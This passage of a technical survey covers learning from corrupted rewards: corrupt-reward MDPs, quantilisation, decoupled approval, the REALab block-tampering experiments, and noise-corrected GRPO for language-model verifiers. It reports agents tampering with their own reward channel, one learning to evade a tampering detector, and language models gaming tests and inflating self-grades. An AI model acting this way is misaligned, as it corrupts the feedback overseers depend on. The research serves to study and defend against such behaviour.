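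Once the learner knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary MDP. Everitt and colleagues let it switch to UCRL2, a standard algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so that the average regret per step falls towards zero. The same is true of the Bayesian learner that did so badly with ordinary feedback, provided that its prior gives every CRMDP in the class some probability. If its regret grew in proportion to time in any one of them, its expected regret under that prior would eventually exceed that of the learner that explores and then switches. This cannot happen, because a Bayesian learner minimises that expected regret.

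These results concern very long runs. For the example with a diameter of 3, the constants in the proof give no useful upper bound on average regret per step after a million steps. The bound is about 0.4 after a billion steps and about 0.013 after a trillion.

### Errors must depend on the observer

The majority vote relies on the assumption that whether a report is wrong may depend on the state in which the learner receives it, but not on the state it describes. This is reasonable for a broken sensor. Water in the robot's electronics garbles everything it hears in the shower, including reports about the kitchen, but the robot hears correctly once it has dried off in the kitchen.

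But suppose the robot asks the people in each room whether it should shower, and they all wrongly believe that showering cleans the house. The vote is then unanimous and wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations need different assumptions. If the designers can't limit the errors at all, the no-free-lunch theorem still applies, because the learner can't distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

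Everitt and colleagues used the theorem to compare several sources of information about rewards:

| Source | What the learner can find out, and from where | Is the theorem's condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | The reward of a state, only from that state | Only if no state is corrupt |
| Watching a person act | The relative value of states within a few steps of the current one | Often not |
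| Stories that convey values | The value of any state that a story can describe, from anywhere the learner can hear one | Realistically, yes |
| Occasional careful human evaluation | The value of any state, from a safe place such as the laboratory | Realistically, yes |

Learning by watching a person is the doubtful case. Some researchers argued at the time that a learner that treats a person's actions as evidence has no reason to corrupt that evidence, but others disagreed. Everitt and colleagues respond with a two-state example. The robot can learn about the person's wishes only in state 2, where it always sees the person trying to stay. Perhaps the person does want to stay but succeeds only half of the time. Or perhaps the person wants to go to state 1 and succeeds half of the time, while the robot misreads every attempt because state 2 is corrupt. Under both explanations, the pair leaves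 state 2 half of the time, so the robot can't tell which is true however long it watches. If the robot thinks misreadings are rare, it settles in state 2, which is the worst possible result if the person wants to be in state 1.

The example is somewhat contrived, and the paper suggests that such learners may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones. It recommends combining several sources, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents.

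### Checking a state against its neighbours

Somebody has to provide decoupled feedback, but ordinary rewards can sometimes be enough. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* for cases where the designers know that the true reward changes gradually between similar states and that corruption produces sudden jumps.

The designers supply a distance between states such that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than their distance. For each state, the algorithm counts how many other states have observed rewards that differ from its own by more than this distance. It marks the state with the most violations as corrupt, checks the next one against the states that remain, and continues until it reaches a state with no violations left. If every corrupt state has more violations with the correct states than any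 correct state has in total, the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states.

One test used a grid of 25 cells with a goal in the top left corner. The true reward was 10 at the goal and fell to 6 at the far edges. Two other corners had an observed reward of 11 but a true reward of 6. A cell next to one of these corners had a reward of 7, a difference of 4 over a distance of 1. Each corrupt corner broke the rule with eight cells, and no correct cell broke it with more than two. The algorithm found the corrupt corners and gave each the lowest reward that the correct cells allowed, which was 6, the true value.

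A standard learning algorithm went straight to a corrupt corner and earned an average true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection step it earned 64, the same as with the true rewards, but needed about 1.8 times as many episodes. In a second grid, where the best route ran through corrupt cells, it again reached 64, with about twice as many episodes. These environments are tiny, and the researchers chose a distance that suited them. A corrupt region whose observed reward rose gently towards its centre would not break the rule anywhere, so the algorithm would miss it.

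### Quantilisation

When a learner has only ordinary rewards and its designers know nothing about how those rewards vary, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it stop looking for the best state. Their method adapts quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The learner visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

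In the earlier ten-state example, a learner that maximises the observed reward loses 0.9 per step. With a threshold of 0.55, a quantiliser picks at random from states 6 to 10, whose true rewards are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.62, so the expected loss is 0.38.

The general bound assumes the easy environment described earlier, with at most *q* corrupt states out of *n*. Because high rewards are common in such an environment, at least (1 − δ)*n* states lie above the threshold. In the worst case, *q* of these are corrupt and have a true reward of zero, while the others have a true reward of at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

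δ × (1 − *q* / ((1 − δ)*n*))

A higher threshold raises the reward of the good states but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*q*/*n*), and the long-run regret per step is then at most

1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))²

This equals 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, 0.19 if one in a hundred is, and 0.75 if a quarter are. For comparison, the learners in the impossibility theorem lose close to 1 per step with only two corrupt states among many.

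Quantilisation therefore helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones and a maximiser would seek out the corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that it has no advantage if corruption falls on states at random.

Ordinary random exploration is no substitute for a quantiliser. Suppose that one action leads to a good state with an observed and true reward of 0.99, and 99 other actions all lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A learner that adds randomness to its choice of action still ends up in the corrupt state nearly every time, but a quantiliser chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the good one half of the time.

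Few real tasks let an agent collect high rewards by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues also define a quantiliser that chooses among policies. The policies with the highest observed rewards may all be different routes to the same corrupt state, so the quantiliser picks randomly among policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states, favouring those whose rewards come from many states. The regret bound has the same form, but the usable threshold is often close to zero, because an agent that must travel between rewards spends only a small part of its time at each. Everitt and colleagues describe this version as unsuitable for practical use because it has to estimate the value of every policy that the environment allows.

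#### The 2017 simulations

The researchers also ran quantilisers in the 25-cell gridworld where Q-learning got stuck on a corrupt cell. The table gives average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps. Softmax is a version of Q-learning that picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimates.

| Goal cells | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
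|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

With two or four goal cells, the quantilisers did far better than Q-learning. Their results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, because a run that settles on a goal earns about 0.9 and one that settles on the corrupt cell earns nothing.

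Since empty cells have a reward of 0.1, all three thresholds leave the same candidates, the goal cells and the corrupt cell. A quantiliser that followed the definition would therefore earn about 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to this, but with one goal the quantilisers with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 earned far less. The paper does not discuss this gap, which may have arisen because the simulated agent did not choose evenly among the candidates. The simulations support the idea that random choice helps when there are several good options, but they are weak evidence for the size of the bound.

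### Decoupled approval

Feedback about random states has a practical drawback, because most of them have little to do with what the learner is doing. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same principle to actions by letting the learner ask about one action while it carries out another.

The feedback in their method is approval, a supervisor's score for an action in the current state. Unlike a reward, the score is meant to account for all of the action's consequences, so the learner can choose actions with high approval without planning ahead. This myopic optimisation never reinforces an action for creating an opportunity to tamper later.

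An agent might still tamper when tampering takes only one action. Suppose it can either work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. An ordinary approval learner is scored on the action it takes, so it receives 10 for pressing and 1 for working, and learns to press.

A decoupled approval learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other, which is called the query. It then changes the probability of the query, using the score that it observes. Let *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) be the probability of pressing, as in the boat example, and start with *p* = 0.5. The slope of the log-probability with respect to *z* is then +0.5 for pressing and −0.5 for working. The four combinations are equally likely:

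| Action taken | Query | Observed score | Score × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Press | 0 + 10 = 10 | +5.0 |
| Press | Work | 1 + 10 = 11 | −5.5 |
| Work | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |

The average is −0.25, so pressing becomes less likely. The average would also be −0.25 without the button. For the ordinary approval learner, the average is (10 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5)/2 = +2.25, so pressing becomes more likely.

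The cancellation holds for any number of actions. Write the observed score as the approval of the query *k* plus a corruption *c* that depends only on the state that the taken action leads to. The expected update is

average of (approval of *k* × slope of log *π*(*k*)) + average of (*c* × slope of log *π*(*k*))

where *π*(*k*) is the probability of drawing *k*. The taken action and the query are independent, so the second term equals the average of *c* times the average slope. The average slope is zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, and any change that raises some of them lowers the others by the same total. What remains is the update that the learner would make without corruption. Uesato and colleagues compare the effect to that of a supervisor who scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out, when it cannot yet have done any damage.

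The corruption cancels only on average. In the example, single updates are as large as 5.5 while their average is 0.25, and the learner needs about 220 of them before the random variation in their mean shrinks to 0.25. Corruption that would have misled an ordinary learner becomes noise, and the learner needs more data to average it out.

A version for Q-learning, which estimates the approval of each action, needs one more correction. The policy changes during training, and when it favours the button, both presses and queries about pressing become more frequent. Over the whole run, queries about the button therefore tend to coincide with inflated scores, even though the action and the query are drawn independently at each step. Uesato and colleagues remove this effect by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query. They tested the correction on nearly the same problem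 as the button example, with 100 runs from random starting estimates. The learner favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs with the correction, in 15 without it, and in none with ordinary approval.

The policy gradient version of decoupled approval earned at least 80% of the supervisor's own true reward in all 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. Ordinary approval did so in 35% of them.

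### Experiments with movable reward blocks

To test whether neural networks trained in a more complex world would behave the same way, the researchers needed an environment in which an agent could tamper with its own feedback. They used REALab, a 3D simulation that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had built for this purpose. It passes each reward or approval score to the agent through two blocks in the room, encoding the score as the distance between them along one axis. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving the offset block distorts the next reading, and moving the base block distorts all later ones.

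In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Eating the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to eat the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

They compared the following agents:

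- Standard RL learned from true rewards that reached it through the blocks.
- The non-embedded agent received the same rewards directly, so it had nothing to gain from the blocks.
- The tampering-detector agent was a standard RL agent with an added penalty. A neural network estimated the probability of tampering, and the episode ended if this exceeded 0.5.
- The ordinary approval agents received approval scores through the blocks for the actions they took.
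- The decoupled approval agents received scores through the blocks for separate queries.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Non-embedded | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
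| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The non-embedded agent's 6% tampering rate comes from accidental collisions, and decoupled approval with policy gradients matched it. Most of the improvement over standard RL came from approval and myopic optimisation, since even the ordinary approval agents tampered in only 18% and 26% of episodes, when their route to the apples passed near the blocks. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering above the accidental rate, although the two policy gradient agents' scores, 13.4 and 13.7, are too close to tell apart with two training runs each.

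The agent that trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Before that, the detector had caught every episode of tampering by a standard RL agent it had not seen before.

A second task, with objects to collect and objects to avoid, used a supervisor that disapproved of tampering. All the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard RL. Decoupling mattered in the first task because the supervisor there didn't take tampering into account, which is more realistic if supervisors can't recognise every kind of tampering.

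The approval scores in these experiments came from the non-embedded agent, which had learned from the true rewards. The experiments therefore show that a good supervisor's scores can remain useful when sent through a corruptible channel, but not how to get such scores when no one has a secure measure of the true reward. They also date from 2020 and used small game-playing agents that took up to about 100 million steps to train, far more than any human supervisor could score.

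### What the cancellation assumes

The proof assumes that approval is accurate and that corruption shifts the scores of all queries equally. Supervisors may find it harder than usual to give accurate approval because they have to judge actions whose results they never see. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption of equal shifts too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which inflate the score only for queries about themselves.

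Suppose that pressing the button adds 10 only when the query is also "press". The expected change in *z* is then proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(10*p* − 1)

This is negative if the agent presses less than 10% of the time and positive if it presses more often. Decoupled approval therefore makes the habit die out if it starts below that rate and reinforces it if it starts above, whereas ordinary approval reinforces it from any starting point. The example is consistent with the paper's suggestion, left for future work, that some protection may remain as long as self-aggrandising actions are unlikely enough.

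### Later tests on language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is one of two later studies that tested related ideas on language models, though neither sampled the query independently of the action. It kept the myopic half of the method and added approval that looks ahead without observing an action's results. In one environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but did better on unseen high-quality tests. *MONA* also proves that such a model still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, which is the problem that decoupled queries address. In addition, it found that multi-step hacking could return when the approval depended on outcomes.

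Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer questions and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, the Llama model's reward on a summarisation task rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the models still graded themselves but an external check set the reward, the gap between grade and accuracy on summaries was about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Cutting the link between grade and reward removed the incentive to inflate grades, but the models were still overconfident without it.

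## Correcting random reward errors when their rates are known

A learner that knows the rates of random errors can correct for them on average, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to it. Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a corrected number whose average equals the true reward. The idea comes from supervised learning, where Natarajan and colleagues used it for mislabelled training data in 2013. Researchers now apply it to the verifiers that mark language models' answers.

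### The confusion matrix and the surrogate reward

A confusion matrix lists how often each true reward turns into each observed reward. For a verifier with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, it looks like this:

| True reward | Probability of observing 0 | Probability of observing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Youden's index is *J* = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. It equals the determinant of the matrix, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2.

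The surrogate reward is the number that the learner uses in place of the observed reward. Call it *u* when the observed reward is 1 and *v* when the observed reward is 0. Its average should be 1 when the true reward is 1, and 0 when the true reward is 0:

0.8*u* + 0.2*v* = 1

0.1*u* + 0.9*v* = 0

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives 0.7*u* − 0.7*v* = 1, so *u* and *v* differ by 1/0.7. The lower equation then gives *v* = −0.1/0.7, about −0.14, and therefore *u* = 0.9/0.7, about 1.29. For any false-positive rate *a* and any false-negative rate *b* with *J* = 1 − *a* − *b* above zero, the same steps give

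surrogate reward = (observed reward − *a*) / *J*

Neither 1.29 nor −0.14 is a possible true reward, so every surrogate reward is wrong. The surrogate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero.

With more than two reward levels, there is one equation for each true reward. In matrix form the equations are *C* × surrogate rewards = true rewards, so the surrogates are the inverse of *C* times the list of true rewards. Suppose the rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and each is observed correctly 80% of the time and mistaken for each of the other two 10% of the time. The surrogates are then −1.43, 0 and 1.43. A true reward of 1 has an average surrogate of 0.8 × 1.43 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 1.43 = 1. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as one level. Narrower intervals lose less detail but make the matrix larger.

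The surrogate also removes the bias towards longer episodes. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a true reward of 1, or wander for ten steps with a true reward of 0 at each step. With the verifier above, the average observed total is 0.8 for finishing and 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 for wandering, so an uncorrected learner wanders. The average surrogate total is 1 for finishing and 0 for wandering.

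### The cost in data

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the correct long-run value of every action, with probability 1, in any MDP with finitely many states and actions. As in ordinary Q-learning, the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, for example 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

They also bound the number of samples. Their bound is for a phased version of Q-learning that can ask a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. To come within ε of the best value in every state with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of calls at most proportional to

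(|*S*||*A*|*T* / (ε²(1 − γ)²*J*²)) × log(|*S*||*A*|*T* / δ)

Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, *T* is the number of phases, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Only the factor 1/*J*² comes from the reward errors, and it roughly doubles the bound at *J* = 0.7 and multiplies it by 100 at *J* = 0.1. With more than two reward levels, the determinant of the confusion matrix replaces *J*.

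The reason is that the two surrogate values lie 1/*J* apart, so the variance of the surrogate reward is the variance of the observed reward divided by *J*². For an action whose true reward is 1 in half of the trials, the table shows how many trials it takes to estimate the average true reward with a standard error of 0.05.

| False-positive and false-negative rates | *J* | Surrogate for an observed 1 | Surrogate for an observed 0 | Variance | Trials needed |
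|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 10% and 20% | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.51 | 202 |
| 30% and 40% | 0.3 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 2.75 | 1,100 |
| 40% and 50% | 0.1 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 24.75 | 9,900 |

At *J* = 0 the formula divides by zero, because right and wrong then produce identical observations. Even without the correction, a learner that compares two actions needs roughly 1/*J*² times as many trials, because the gap between them shrinks to *J* times its original size while the noise stays about the same.

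Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the observed and surrogate rewards, which adds some bias but reduces variance. They also combined the surrogate with a running average of recent rewards, a technique from Romoff and colleagues. The combination sped up learning in several experiments, whereas the running average alone generally did not lead to the best policy.

### Estimating the matrix

When the error rates are unknown, the learner can estimate them from repeated visits if the true reward for each action in each state is always the same. It treats the reward observed most often for that action and state as the true one, then counts how often the observations differ from it.

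Suppose the learner tries two actions 100 times each and observes a reward of 1 on 78 trials of the first and 12 trials of the second. The majority rewards are 1 and 0, respectively, so the algorithm estimates a false-negative rate of 22% and a false-positive rate of 12%. It pools these counts over all states and actions and updates them as observations arrive.

The method fails if the true reward is itself random, because the true reward is then only partially identifiable. An action whose true reward is 1 on 78% of trials, observed without error, produces the same data as an action whose true reward is always 1, observed with a false-negative rate of 22%. The majority of observed rewards can also be wrong. A verifier that rejects 60% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones has a *J* of 0.4, so the correction would work if the learner knew the rates, but a majority vote would label every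 right answer as wrong.

### The 2018 experiments

The experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games. In CartPole, the learner balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 per step, up to 200 per episode. The researchers changed some of these rewards to −1, and a parameter ω set the amount of noise. The table gives average scores for Q-learning.

| Noise (ω) | Observed rewards | Surrogate, known matrix | Surrogate, estimated matrix |
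|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
| 0.3 | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
| 0.7 | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |

The correction made little difference with light noise but a large difference with heavy noise. Using the known matrix raised the total score of PPO, a standard policy gradient method, over five Atari games by 70%, 120% and 757% at the same three noise settings. Using the estimated matrix raised it by 85%, 81% and 649%. The largest percentages are so high because uncorrected learning did very badly. In Phoenix at ω = 0.7, it scored only 126.5, compared with 4,970.4 for the surrogate. The gains were also uneven, and at ω = 0.3 the estimated matrix lowered the score in Seaquest from 408.7 to 262.4.

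In some runs, the learner learned faster from surrogate rewards than from the true ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the leftover randomness made the learner explore more. Most settings had three training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### The distributional reward critic

The estimation method treats every state separately, although similar states often have similar rewards, and it needs the possible reward levels in advance. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) removes both limitations.

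Their error model divides the range of rewards into equal intervals. An error moves a reward to another interval but keeps its position within the interval. With three intervals between 0 and 3, a true reward of 0.4 might appear as 1.4 or 2.4. A confusion matrix gives the probability of each move. The model can approximate any random change that stays in the range, to within the width of one interval.

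The critic is a neural network trained alongside the policy. For each combination of state, action and next state, it predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall in each interval, and the learner treats the most likely interval as the true one. If the observed reward is 2.4 and the lowest interval is the most likely, the learner subtracts two interval widths and uses 0.4. Because the network generalises, visits to similar states can improve its predictions for a state that the learner has visited only once.

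High rewards are rare early in training, and an ordinary classification loss would encourage the network to assign them to the most common interval. Chen and colleagues therefore give an observation up to twice the weight if it is far from the network's prediction.

A more general version also estimates the range of rewards and the number of intervals. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and compares their losses. A critic with too few intervals merges distinct errors and has a misleadingly low loss. The loss rises with the number of intervals and levels off at the correct number, so the algorithm looks for that point.

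The critics were best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. The errors in those settings followed the interval model that the critics assume. Under other continuous errors, they performed about as well as methods that rely on stronger assumptions. Like a majority vote, the critics still depend on the true reward being the most likely observation.

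This approach suits robots and games better than language models, which rarely write the same long response twice. A network that predicted the verifier's mark from the text of a response would be a second verifier with its own errors. Work on language models has therefore tried to measure the two error rates directly instead.

### Backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues derive two corrections for policy gradient training, in which each response's reward multiplies the slope of the log-probability of that response. The backward correction replaces the observed reward with the surrogate reward. The forward correction leaves the reward alone and uses a weight that depends only on the false-negative rate *b*:

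- a rewarded response has the weight *b*
- an unrewarded response has the weight *b* − 1

With the verifier above, these are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −*J*, for a wrong one. On average, the update therefore only pushes wrong responses down. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, this has the same average effect as pushing right responses up, so the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier, at 0.7 times the size.

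Needing only the false-negative rate is an advantage, because the false-positive rate is often harder to measure. But the two corrections are closely related, since the forward weight equals *J* × (surrogate reward − 1). It also equals the observed reward minus the constant 1 − *b*. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average update, because the average slope is zero, as in the proof for decoupled approval. Even the uncorrected reward therefore gives the right direction on average, and an incorrect estimate of *b* does not change that direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant still matters in practice, when groups are small and training limits the size of each update.

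### How GRPO cancels the correction

For a 0/1 reward, the surrogate is a linear rescaling of the observed reward. GRPO removes any such rescaling by subtracting the mean of the group's rewards and dividing by their standard deviation.

In the group of eight where the verifier rewards four responses, the advantages before correction are +1 and −1. The surrogate rewards are 1.29 and −0.14, with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are again (1.29 − 0.57)/0.71 = +1 and (−0.14 − 0.57)/0.71 = −1. Correcting the rewards before running standard GRPO therefore has no effect. Subtracting the group mean alone also cancels the forward correction.

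Cai and colleagues therefore put their corrections in place of the normalised advantage. The backward version subtracts the average surrogate reward of the other responses in the group and divides by a fixed or slowly changing number, never by the group's own standard deviation. The forward version uses the weights directly, without subtracting a group mean. Here are the resulting multipliers for our verifier, with the fixed number set to 1:

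| Observed rewards in the group | Response | Standard GRPO | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 1s, four 0s | rewarded | +1.00 | +0.82 | +0.20 |
| | unrewarded | −1.00 | −0.82 | −0.80 |
| One 1, seven 0s | rewarded | +2.65 | +1.43 | +0.20 |
| | unrewarded | −0.38 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Eight 0s | unrewarded | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

If the single rewarded response in the middle group is a false positive, both corrections reinforce it less than standard GRPO does. The backward correction does so because it omits the division by the standard deviation, while its division by *J* makes every multiplier larger. A comparison with standard GRPO therefore tests both changes at once.

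### Results with the backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. They first flipped a perfect verifier's marks at random, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. Training with either correction gave results close to those of training without errors.

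Training on these noisy rewards without correction also made Llama-3.2-3B worse outside mathematics. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Accuracy was 73.8% with the backward correction and 74.2% with the forward correction. Random errors should still leave the average update pointing in the right direction, so such a large drop suggests that the uncorrected run was unstable for some other reason.

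The researchers also tested the corrections with inaccurate rates. The backward correction did well when the rates were understated and worse when they were overstated. With assumed rates of 20% and 30%, for instance, the backward correction divides by 0.5 instead of 0.7, which makes every update 40% too large. The forward correction's results barely changed, as one would expect, since inaccurate rates only shift all its weights by the same constant.

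For the tests with real errors, the main verifier was a rule-based checker, whose errors are mostly false negatives. To estimate its false-negative rate during training, the researchers sent a random 10% of the responses it rejected to TinyV, a small language model trained as a verifier. Suppose the checker accepts 400 responses and rejects 620, and TinyV overturns 12 of the 62 rejections it reviews. The estimated number of false negatives is then 12/0.1 = 120, and the estimated rate is 120/(120 + 400), or 23%. A moving average smooths the estimate as the model changes. This calculation assumes that every response the checker accepts is correct and that TinyV makes no mistakes.

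The table shows average percent accuracy on the six benchmarks. "With appeals" means a response counts as right if TinyV overturns its rejection.

| Model | Before training | Checker alone | With appeals | With appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
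| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

On single attempts, the correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the checker alone, a much smaller gain than training itself produced. When measured by the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, it was ahead for two models and slightly behind for the other two.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, keep GRPO's division by a standard deviation but change which one it uses. They first show how random errors distort the average update. Compared with a perfect verifier, GRPO's update shrinks by the factor

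*J* × (standard deviation of the true rewards) / (standard deviation of the observed rewards)

With our verifier, this factor is 0.70 on a prompt that the model answers correctly half of the time, but only 0.45 on one it answers correctly 5% of the time. The factor is lower on the harder prompt because errors add spread to a group of rewards that would otherwise have almost none, and GRPO divides by that spread. The shrinkage matters because training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the reward signal is weaker relative to that penalty, the model settles at a lower accuracy.

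The method corrects the mean with the surrogate reward and divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. It calculates this estimate in three steps, here for the group with four rewarded responses:

1. The variance of the surrogate rewards, dividing by seven, is 0.583, and their mean is 0.571.
2. Verifier errors add an expected variance of (0.571 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.429 × 0.1 × 0.9)/0.7², which is 0.265.
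3. The difference, 0.318, estimates the variance of the true rewards. Its square root is 0.56, so the advantages become ±1.27.

The estimate is unreliable in small groups. For a group with one rewarded response out of eight, the same calculation raises that response's advantage from 2.65 to 4.85, even though a lone reward on a hard prompt is quite likely to be a false positive. The estimated variance can also be negative, in which case the algorithm substitutes a small positive number that determines how large the advantages become.

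Dr. GRPO ("done right"), a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, avoids this problem. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant part of the surrogate, and the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*. The average reward update then equals the one a perfect verifier would give. Most of the experiments use this variant.

#### Results with random flips

El Mansouri and colleagues trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and flipped the rewards at random. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, after training with Dr. GRPO. Without flipped rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.33% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.69%.

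| False-positive and false-negative rates | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 10% and 20% | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 20% and 30% | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 30% and 40% | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 40% and 50% | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

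The corrected runs beat the uncorrected ones in every row. On the harder MATH benchmark, with error rates of 10% and 20%, the correction raised Qwen3-4B from 39.49% to 45.16%, but training without errors reached 52.24%. This gap is unsurprising, because the corrected update is unbiased but still has a higher variance. The corrected Llama model beat its error-free run by about 5 points, which is harder to explain. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularisation.

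#### Results with real reward models

For real errors, the researchers used pre-trained reward models as verifiers. They set aside 20% of the training problems, altered half of the correct solutions by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted how often the reward model misjudged the correct and the altered solutions. On GSM8K this gave 747 right and 747 wrong solutions. By their bound, that is enough to estimate *J* to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence, a relative error of up to 18% to 24% for the two reward models they tested on mathematics. An error in *J* only makes the updates too large or too small.

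| Task | Reward model | False-positive and false-negative rates | Trained model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% and 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.61 | 74.88 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% and 32.4% | Llama-3.2-1B | 63.98 | 68.50 |
| GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% and 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.90 | 73.20 |
| GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% and 39.2% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.52 | 59.21 |
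| APPS (programming) | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% and 23.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.01 | 10.50 |
| APPS (programming) | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% and 23.3% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.55 | 8.68 |

Multiplying every advantage by 1/*J* has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for leaving the starting model, so a run with uncorrected rewards and a better-tuned penalty might do as well. Gupta and Joshi raise the related concern that the training did not use clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change a response's probability. When El Mansouri and colleagues added clipping in a short test, the uncorrected run improved by about 6 points, but they report that the correction was still useful.

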